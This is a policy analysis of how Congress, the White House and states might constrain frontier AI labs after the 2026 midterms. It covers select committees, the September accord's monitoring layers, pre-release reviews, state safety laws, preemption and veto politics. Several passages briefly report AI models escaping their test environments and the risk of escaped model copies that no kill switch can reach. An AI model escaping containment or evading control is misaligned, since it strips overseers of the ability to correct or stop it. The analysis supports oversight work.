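Several Democrats think responsibility for AI is split among too many committees for effective oversight. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has the main jurisdiction over the labs, but Banking handles chip exports and Homeland Security often handles federal investigations. In September, Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona filed a resolution to create a select committee, a special panel with a single subject, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). The committee could subpoena executives, their communications and their finances. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan version that month. Hickenlooper suggested that such a panel could work alongside existing committees.

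In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, backed the joint committee that Van Hollen favored. It cited the danger of automated AI research, which it considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint committee would spare the labs from answering the same questions twice and could give both chambers the same evidence. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, and Van Hollen's defeat has made that less likely.

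The future House chairs who oppose a special panel have a practical argument as well as a territorial one. Their committees can issue subpoenas in January, whereas a new panel would first need a vote, members, rules and a staff with security clearances. The House created its January 6 committee at the end of June 2021, and the committee issued its first subpoenas almost three months later. But it later interviewed more than 1,000 people, which no ordinary committee would have had time to do. Democrats could get some of both advantages by letting an existing committee demand the labs' records in January and pass them to a special panel later.

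### Do investigations change anything?

The best research on this question is about presidents. *Investigating the President* (2016), by the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, uses data on almost 12,000 days of investigative hearings between 1898 and 2014. For the years from 1953 on, when polls were regular, they compared the number of hearing days in a month with the president's approval rating, controlling for factors such as the economy and war. Twenty extra hearing days in a month were associated with a drop in approval of about 2.5 percentage points.

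Congress may investigate more when a president is already in trouble. To test whether investigations themselves hurt the president, Kriner and Schickler also ran a survey experiment in which people read about alleged misconduct. The same allegations hurt the president more when they came from a congressional committee than when they had no link to Congress.

A less popular president may then give way to limit the damage. In February 1976, while a Senate committee under Frank Church was still investigating the intelligence agencies, President Ford issued an executive order banning political assassination, although Congress had not passed a law against it.

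These findings apply most directly to Trump's own AI policy. Hearings that embarrassed the administration might push it to supervise the labs more closely. But twenty hearing days a month is about one every working day, and AI will get only some of Congress's hearing time. Trump also cannot run again, so a small fall in his approval rating may worry Republican candidates more than it worries him.

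They apply less well to companies. A lab's future doesn't depend on an approval rating, and its customers may keep using a product from a company they dislike. Facebook's share price rose 4.5 percent on the day in April 2018 when Mark Zuckerberg first testified to the Senate about the company's handling of personal data. But a company's board can remove its chief executive far more easily than Congress can remove a president. John Stumpf, the head of Wells Fargo, resigned 22 days after the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in September 2016 about accounts the bank had opened without customers' consent. Regulators had already fined the bank $185 million, so the senators were adding to a scandal whose facts were established.

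Skeptics say that hearings produce little besides publicity, and the record on AI so far supports them. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal that the government should license the most powerful models. Congress never created an agency to do so. In a discussion published as *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, recalled that the talk of regulation in that period "lasted about six months and it's gone". He thinks the midterms may have created another opportunity, but that the outcome is "very much up for grabs".

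Altman was a friendly witness in 2023, however, and the senators had few internal documents to challenge him with. Backpage had to hand over records, which showed that its staff had edited ads to remove signs of crime before publishing them. It closed its adult section within hours of the subcommittee's report, but it was already under pressure because Visa and Mastercard had stopped handling payments for its ads. An AI lab has far more customers and money than Backpage had, and it could withstand a bad report for longer. That would be harder if the documents showed that its staff had warned of an incident before it happened, because the victims could use that evidence in court.

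## The view that the limits will come from the White House and the states

Six AI companies should have hired outside auditors at the White House's request by January 2027, the earliest a Democratic committee could subpoena a lab. California has required the largest labs to publish safety plans since January 2026. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. If this continues, the president and the states will set most of the limits on labs before the 2028 election, and Congress will help mainly by leaving state laws in place.

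Hardly anyone recommends leaving the limits to both the White House and the states, so the view makes more sense as a forecast than as a plan. Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves, and state officials defend their own laws. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the White House's power over the labs in detail, but argues that Congress must limit it. Massie comes closest, since he has given up on Congress and would rather rely on a president and cabinet secretaries.

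### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks it describes:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during both training and use
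2. an internal team that confirms the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors

Because the accord covers training, it applies on paper even to models that a lab never sells. It also calls for companies to ensure their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

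The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are supposed to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

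A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a lab that received its first report in 2028 would still have kept its commitment. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, with audits every six months, would have been much stricter.

The companies agreed the dates with the SI Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The members can use their departments' existing powers, but a presidential task force cannot by itself fine a company or halt a training run. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

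The executive order on terminology that he signed the same day imposes nothing on labs either. In it, Trump instructs his science adviser to draft a legal definition within 60 days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). This is the part most likely to matter later, because the definition could be used to set which systems future federal rules cover.

### Approval before release

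No federal statute requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model. Trump's order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary 30-day review, said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of concerns about the models' hacking abilities. It used its power to control exports, under which sharing sensitive technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

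The government changed its mind quickly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies on 26 June, then lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day.

OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without waiting for a directive of its own, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. By mid-July it was also deciding which companies could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programs, as Constantin (2026) reported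 in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House still called participation voluntary.

The administration finished a framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models, which companies do not release for download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible for the decision.

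The law therefore doesn't require a lab to get approval before releasing a leading closed model, but it would be rash to release one without the White House's consent. The Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other lab. OpenAI's caution two weeks later is consistent with that argument.

So far the approvals have delayed the labs only briefly. Fable 5 was unavailable for about two and a half weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its limited release. Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for the public, so a lab could use an earlier version to automate its research for months without a review.

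The framework's exclusion of open models from review is harder to defend. A company can withdraw a closed model if it turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did, but it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What the president can drop

Only one of the White House's measures has had the force of law against a lab.

| Measure | Force on a lab | Who can end it |
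|---|---|---|
| September accord and its deadlines | None | The president or any signatory |
| 30-day review before release | None on paper | The president |
| September order on terminology | None, since it instructs agencies | The president |
| Export directive against Anthropic | Binding until 30 June | The Commerce Department, which lifted it |
| California's SB 53 | Binding, with civil penalties | California, Congress or a court |

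Export controls are a powerful tool. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill, and federal law exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A directive could also disrupt research, because labs employ many foreign nationals who would lose access to the model they were working on. But export controls govern foreigners' access to technology, so they would not stop a team of American citizens from training a more capable model in an American data center.

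Trump will remain president until after the November 2028 election, so until then the accord depends on him and not on a successor. He could change his mind about it, since he was calling AI safety warnings a "hoax" in the same month that he signed it. The companies can also leave. If a lab fell behind its rivals, it might decide that its auditor was too slow and quit, and the president could do little except complain or find an unrelated way to punish it.

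The president has ways to punish AI labs. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and the two sides are still in court. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps because he or his family had invested in the rival. Labs may be more careful when they cannot predict what officials will punish, but they may focus on pleasing the president instead of making their models safer.

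### What the states require

State laws are easier to rely on because their text is public. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

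| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

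The figures in the table come from a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, which notes that the state penalties may be tougher than they look because a state could find several violations on the same day. Even so, a $3 million penalty is only 0.6 percent of the revenue of a company just above California's threshold, and the leading labs are far larger.

Two provisions of SB 53 matter more than its fines. The first requires a large developer to follow the safety plan it has published, and California's attorney general can penalize it if it doesn't. If a lab wrote the accord's outside audits into its plan, California could enforce them even after Trump had lost interest. The lab could still amend the plan, but the second provision would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

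The other provision requires a large developer to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks it has found in using its own models internally. The White House's review might never cover a model that a lab keeps to automate its research, but California should at least hear about the risks the lab has identified. But the state cannot order the lab to stop using the model, and it depends on the lab to assess those risks honestly.

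The Illinois bill deals with the second weakness by requiring independent audits. In September 2026 California also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If these systems start soon enough, they could help show whether the auditors that labs hire under the accord are qualified. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement.

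None of these measures lets a state block a dangerous model, and Democratic governors are partly responsible. In 2024 Gov. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature put a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, but Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which removed the prohibition. So having 30 Democratic governors will not necessarily produce stronger laws. Most of the new governors take office in January 2027, and a California bill signed that autumn would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, ten months before the election.

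### Florida's case against OpenAI

Attorneys general can act sooner because they can sue under existing laws. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That would go further than any of the three states' frontier AI measures by restricting development as well as release. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, so Democrats are not the only ones willing to act against a lab.

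Florida faces a difficult task because courts usually order a company to stop or repair a particular harm, and a judge may be reluctant to supervise years of research on products that do not exist yet. OpenAI could also appeal any order and ask for it to be suspended in the meantime. But if Florida won, the order would bind the company itself, so OpenAI could not escape it by training its models in another state.

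The state lawsuits against the tobacco industry are the most encouraging precedent for this approach, because they won nationwide limits that Congress had not passed. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in May 1994, and most other states followed. A federal tobacco bill failed in the Senate in June 1998 when its supporters could not get 60 votes. Five months later, the companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards and stop using cartoon characters in advertisements.

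But that took four and a half years from the first lawsuit, and the states had decades of evidence about deaths from smoking. A group of attorneys general who sued a lab in January 2027 would have 22 months before the election. In that time they might force it to hand over documents, as a congressional committee could, but they would get a settlement that changed how it trained models only if the case moved unusually fast or the company was very frightened.

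### The data center votes

Local voters have been stricter than governors. In November they voted for limits in all but one of the data center measures that Trahan counted. These votes directly affect companies, which cannot build where local law forbids it. In September, Newsom signed seven bills on data centers' use of energy and water.

The votes will probably do little to constrain the labs before 2028. A developer that loses one site can look for another among the country's more than 3,000 counties, many of which want the tax revenue. Large data centers also take a year or more to build, so a project that voters blocked in November 2026 might not have been used to train a model before 2028 anyway. The labs' existing data centers are unaffected. If dozens more places adopt limits, the effect could be considerable in the 2030s. But voters were mostly deciding about noise, water and electricity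 bills, and a company that solves those problems may get its permit without making its models any safer.

### The fight over preemption

The states' role depends on whether Congress overrides their laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so they needed no Democratic votes but had to show that the moratorium was a budget measure. The Senate Commerce Committee tried to do this by requiring states to stop regulating AI if they wanted federal money for broadband.

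The plan divided Republicans. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported opposition from Sen. Josh Hawley, Sen. Marsha Blackburn and Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, also asked Congress to drop the plan. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Sen. Ted Cruz, then abandoned it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

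Fewer senators opposed preemption than that vote suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. That November, with Trump's encouragement, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept those laws. A later White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the order protected innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

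An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress has passed no general law on AI development. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI had already sued California over a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. Neither case concerned SB 53, which would be harder to challenge because it does not forbid labs to build anything and several of them already published safety plans voluntarily.

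The states' opponents could still argue that one state may not regulate conduct in the other 49. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs outside California. The decision left room for challenges to laws that burden trade between states without enough local benefit. Labs and the administration may turn to such challenges, despite the uncertain outcome, if Congress will not help them.

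### Could a lab move out of reach?

A state cannot send inspectors into a data center in another state. But if a San Francisco lab trains its next model in Texas, California can still require the company to publish a safety plan and report incidents, because those duties apply to the developer wherever its chips are. The pork decision suggests that California might even be able to bar the company from selling a model in California unless it had met certain safety standards during training.

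If California tried to ban the training run, the company would have a much better case in court. It could also move its headquarters, which would leave California with power over the model mainly when the company sold it to Californians. The state would then have little power over a lab that used the model only for its own research. The objection is therefore right about state bans, but much weaker against duties to disclose and report. To escape those duties completely, a company would have to give up a market of almost 40 million people, and it would still face New York's law from January 2027.

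State disclosure laws and White House pressure also apply at different stages of a model's development. The states can learn how a lab is using a model privately, but they can't stop it. The White House can delay a release but has shown little interest in what labs do before then. A lab that wanted to hand over most of its research to an unreleased model could report the risks to California, hire an auditor under the accord, and go ahead.

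### What a Democratic majority can refuse

Democrats can protect the state laws without Trump's signature by declining to pass a preemption bill, because preemption requires an act of Congress. They could already block an ordinary preemption bill in the outgoing Senate, where Republicans hold 53 seats and need seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster. Hashim and Irwin found that Democrats feared a last-minute Republican bill, which would have to pass by 3 January 2027.

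The new majority mainly blocks two ways Republicans could preempt state AI laws despite a Democratic filibuster. Republicans can no longer use budget reconciliation, as they tried to in 2025, because Democrats will control the budget process in both chambers. They also cannot easily add preemption to a defense or spending bill, because Democratic chairs will lead the negotiations over the text. This is a modest achievement because it only preserves existing limits, but Democrats can be fairly sure of it.

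Democrats in Congress have less control over the administration's lawsuits. Congress could use a spending bill to bar the Justice Department from spending federal money on suing states over AI laws, but Trump would have to sign it. Without that ban, Democratic attorneys general would have to defend each law in court, and a state that depends heavily on broadband money might decide not to pass an AI law.

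Refusing preemption also makes the four Republican votes for a stop order harder to get, and the state laws that Democrats would be protecting include no power to stop a model. If Congress accepted a narrow limit on state reporting rules in return for a working federal power to stop dangerous models, the labs would face a stronger constraint than they do now. But if Trump's officials never used that power, Democrats would have weakened rules that already bind the labs in exchange for a power that had no effect before the election.

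## Whether President Trump would sign, or Congress could pass a law without him

On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress. He also expected Democrats to tire of vetoes within a month or two, after which "you make a deal" (reported by Tom Sanders, 2026, in *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*).

Trump's first term gives that prediction some support. In May 2019 he walked out of a meeting with Democratic leaders, saying he would not work with them on infrastructure while they investigated him. They kept investigating, but within a year he had signed a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico and several pandemic relief laws, all passed by a Democratic House. His threat to veto everything is therefore a poor guide to what he would do with an AI bill. His statements about AI are a better guide,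 although they conflict.

### Trump's record on AI legislation

The White House has already asked Congress for an AI law. On 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework that called for a single national standard in place of many state laws and advised Congress against creating a new body to write rules for AI. Sen. Mark Warner (2026), in *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, said the framework took "some steps in the right direction" but lacked substance. Days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the administration needed a bipartisan bill that could pass both chambers and that he was "very optimistic" about getting something done in 2026, according to Mueller (2026), in *White House doubles down on AI bill*.

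So Trump does not object to every AI law. But the three December bills conflict with his framework on both points, because they would create a regulator and leave stronger state laws in force.

Trump's tone hardened in September, when lab employees and executives began to warn publicly about losing control of AI. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both posts. Five days later he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, as Lau and colleagues reported.

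Trump signed the accord with AI companies on 29 September. When a reporter asked why the companies should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Yet the accord also suggested that making its commitments binding law might eventually "make sense", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This is the closest he has come to endorsing binding rules for the labs. A bill that required the accord's internal controls and outside audits would let him say that Congress had adopted his policy.

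Trump's claim in his post of 14 September that he already had enough power over the labs is a better guide to what he would sign than the word "hoax". His administration had used some of that power in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Trump seems to mind government power over AI much less when he holds it, so some bills are easier for him to sign than others. The MONITOR Act would put his own review system into law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken power away from him, because its stop order would have replaced his other ways of restricting a dangerous model.

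In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" on AI were needed, without giving details. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) adds that China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". This agreement does not commit Trump to any domestic law, but if the two governments agreed on limits to training, he might want a statute himself, because he would need legal authority to make private American labs comply.

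Trump does not appear to have said since the midterms whether he would sign or veto any particular AI bill. On 6 November he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggested on 19 November that Trump might have to rethink his veto strategy on AI because AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. But White House officials spent months before the election working out what he could do without Congress, according to Sanders's Newsweek report. If Trump expects to govern by executive action, he has less reason to bargain over a bill.

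### What Senate Republicans have done

Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills in September 2026. Each bill's sponsor had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that passes a bill immediately unless a senator objects.

Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried first, on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected that such an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another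 delay.

Warner tried to pass his own bill on 29 September, while the AI executives were at the White House. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*) went much further than Kennedy's bill. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable standards, and labs would have had to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Labs would have had 30 days to report most incidents and 72 hours to report an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

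Each objection shows only that one senator was opposed, and senators often make such requests to draw attention to a bill they know a colleague will stop. What Republican senators said that month is better evidence of the party's mood. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Kennedy complaining that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, said he saw no proposal ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in any depth, although the warnings were then at their height.

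The most important Republican effort was a bill that Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, people familiar with the talks told Gold that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower concern than loss of control. By 15 September, Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction". On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. Cruz said on 29 September that he was still working on the bill.

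These talks matter more now than in September. Democrats will set the Senate's agenda from January, but they need four of the 44 Republicans to end debate. Thune and Cruz could bring many colleagues with them. In return, they would probably want a federal law that overrides state rules. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and has opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

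Josh Hawley of Missouri is the Republican senator who most clearly favors mandatory limits. In September he called, on national security grounds, for compulsory testing of models before release, and he already had a bill with Richard Blumenthal to make the Energy Department run a testing program. Hawley praised the administration's informal testing and said he wanted to "put a little more process around it", so he could plausibly support something like the MONITOR Act. He also planned a bill on AI companies' liability.

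Kennedy is the next most likely vote, but he wanted companies to control the kill switch, and the December bills would give that control to the government. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's "hoax" label and was open to writing some industry rules into law, but he is retiring. A strong testing bill would therefore attract one or two Republican senators more easily than four.

The House has more Republican sponsors. Celeste Maloy is helping to write the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. It would also authorize the secretaries of commerce and homeland security and the director of national intelligence to intervene if a system was causing harm. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, joined Josh Gottheimer on a bill for national standards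 to identify and monitor AI agents. Sponsors like these would help if Democrats had to override a veto.

### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that a senator would take little risk by supporting AI safety rules. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI said its own pre-election poll found that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who "support AI safety". That wording is easy to agree with, because hardly anyone opposes safety and it includes no tradeoff.

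Poll questions that present a tradeoff are more informative. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including large majorities of both parties, and 9 percent chose speed. The survey predates the 2026 incidents, so alarm over escaping agents cannot explain the result. But keeping safety rules is much less drastic than shutting down a product that people use.

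None of this establishes that AI decided the election. The NBC exit poll found that AI and data centers mattered a great deal to a majority of voters, but the question combined the two. Many issues can weigh heavily on the same voter, so more voters will say this of an issue than will say it mattered most. Smith noted that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

Broad public support can also fail to move senators when opponents care more. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, a bipartisan proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, although about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favored checks on all gun buyers. AI companies have plenty of money for campaigns, but they lack the millions of committed members that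 the gun lobby had. A Republican senator is more likely to worry about a primary challenger endorsed by Trump than about general-election voters who mildly prefer slower AI.

### Signing under pressure

Trump has signed important bills he opposed when almost everyone in Congress supported them. In 2017 he objected to a bill that imposed sanctions on Russia and limited his power to lift them. The House passed it 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2. He signed it on 2 August, calling it "seriously flawed".

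The law on the Jeffrey Epstein files is a closer match, because Trump also called the campaign to release them a hoax. He spent months trying to stop a House vote on a bill to make the Justice Department release its records. Four Republicans joined every Democrat in signing a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor against the speaker's wishes. Once a vote was certain, many other Republicans did not want to vote against releasing the files. On 16 November 2025 Trump told them to vote yes. Two days later the House passed the bill 427 to 1 and the Senate agreed to it without objection. Trump signed it the next day.

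A handful of defectors had forced a public vote, and the prospect of it changed everyone else's position. Democrats will control the House schedule from January, so they can create the same pressure without a petition. In the Senate, 41 Republicans could still block a final vote on the bill, but they would have to vote publicly against ending debate.

It is hard to find an AI question as simple as whether to release the Epstein files. Whether a company should be able to switch off its most powerful model comes close, and a bill like Kennedy's might pass by a huge margin if Paul could not block it alone. But it would barely constrain the labs. Anthropic shut off both of its restricted models for every customer in June, so at least one lab can already do this. A company also cannot switch off a copy of its model that has escaped to somebody else's computers. Bill Gates, who thinks the technology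 has not reached that point, has argued for mandatory monitoring instead.

Stricter limits on the labs would give senators more reasons to vote no, making a vote of 98 to 2 less likely. A senator might favor outside testing but dislike private verifiers, or accept a stop order but want it to expire. The Russia and Epstein laws mainly imposed duties on the government, but a testing law would impose costs on some of the country's richest companies, which would have months to lobby for changes.

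### Overriding a veto

Presidents from George Washington to Joe Biden vetoed about 1,530 bills, not counting pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. Congress overrode 112 of those vetoes, or roughly 7 percent. Trump vetoed ten measures in his first term, and Congress overrode one.

The 7 percent override rate understates what a very large majority can do, because a president who expects to be overridden often signs the bill. The Russia sanctions law, for example, does not count as an override, although the threat of one probably led Trump to sign it. For a bill with narrower support, the rate overstates the chance of an override. A bill that gets 60 votes in the Senate is seven short of an override even if all its supporters vote for it again, and some may not.

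A bill's supporters may not all vote to override a veto. In the outgoing Congress, two bills passed without recorded opposition, one to help finish a drinking-water pipeline in Colorado and the other concerning the Miccosukee Tribe's land in Florida. Trump vetoed both in December 2025, and the House failed to override either veto in January 2026.

| Vetoed bill | House vote to override | Short of two-thirds by | Republicans voting to override |
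|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado pipeline | 248 to 177 | 36 | 35 |
| Miccosukee land | 236 to 188 | 47 | 24 |

Most House Republicans had raised no objection to these bills until Trump vetoed them. But with 260 Democrats in the new House, 35 Republican defectors would be enough for an override even if every member voted, while 24 would fall just short. Overriding Trump in the House is therefore realistic on a bill that some Republicans strongly want. The Senate is the greater obstacle, because 11 of its 44 Republicans would have to defy him.

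Congress has overridden a Trump veto once. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it would rename military bases that honored Confederate officers and did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Trump had just lost an election and had less than three weeks left in office when the Senate voted, and Congress had passed a defense bill every year for six decades. Even then, Senators Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Paul voted against the override. In 2027 Trump will have more than a year left in office to punish anyone who opposes him.

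Democrats have a more encouraging precedent from 1986, Ronald Reagan's sixth year in office, when he vetoed economic sanctions on apartheid South Africa. A Senate controlled by his own party overrode him by 78 to 21, with 31 of the 53 Republican senators voting against a president who was still popular. The vote followed years of public protest and came a month before midterm elections, and the moral question was clear. An AI bill could come to resemble the sanctions bill if a model caused deaths and the labs' records showed that staff had warned of the danger. Without such an event, Republican senators have less reason to break with Trump over AI than over tariffs, war or his conduct.

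### The defense bill and the chip controls

Congress has passed a defense bill every year since the early 1960s, and members routinely attach unrelated measures. The defense bill that became law over Trump's veto in January 2021 included both AI policy and rules for private businesses. Its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act directed a Commerce Department agency to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and another provision required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them.

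Attaching an AI measure to a defense bill makes the measure harder to oppose. A senator who might block an AI testing bill on its own would have to explain why he had also blocked a military pay raise, and Trump would have to weigh the same problem before vetoing the bill. The measure would still need Republican votes, because senators can filibuster a defense bill too.

But Trump can also refuse to sign until negotiators remove a provision he dislikes, and then blame Democrats for holding up the money. In December 2018 he rejected a spending bill that lacked funds for a border wall and shut down part of the government for 35 days before giving in. Party leaders usually avoid such fights by settling the text in private and dropping whatever would endanger the whole bill. In 2025 they dropped the attempt to override state AI laws from the defense bill in this way.

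The Senate's version of the same bill would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed this requirement, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. That month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers.

Congress is now trying again under better conditions. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its Republican chair, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. The scandal over Jensen Huang increased the pressure in November. A New York Times investigation found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, including some tied to suppliers of China's military, according to Lau and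 colleagues. Members of both parties want stricter controls in this year's defense bill, but lawmakers are looking for Trump's approval to move on them, the Washington Sun reported in December.

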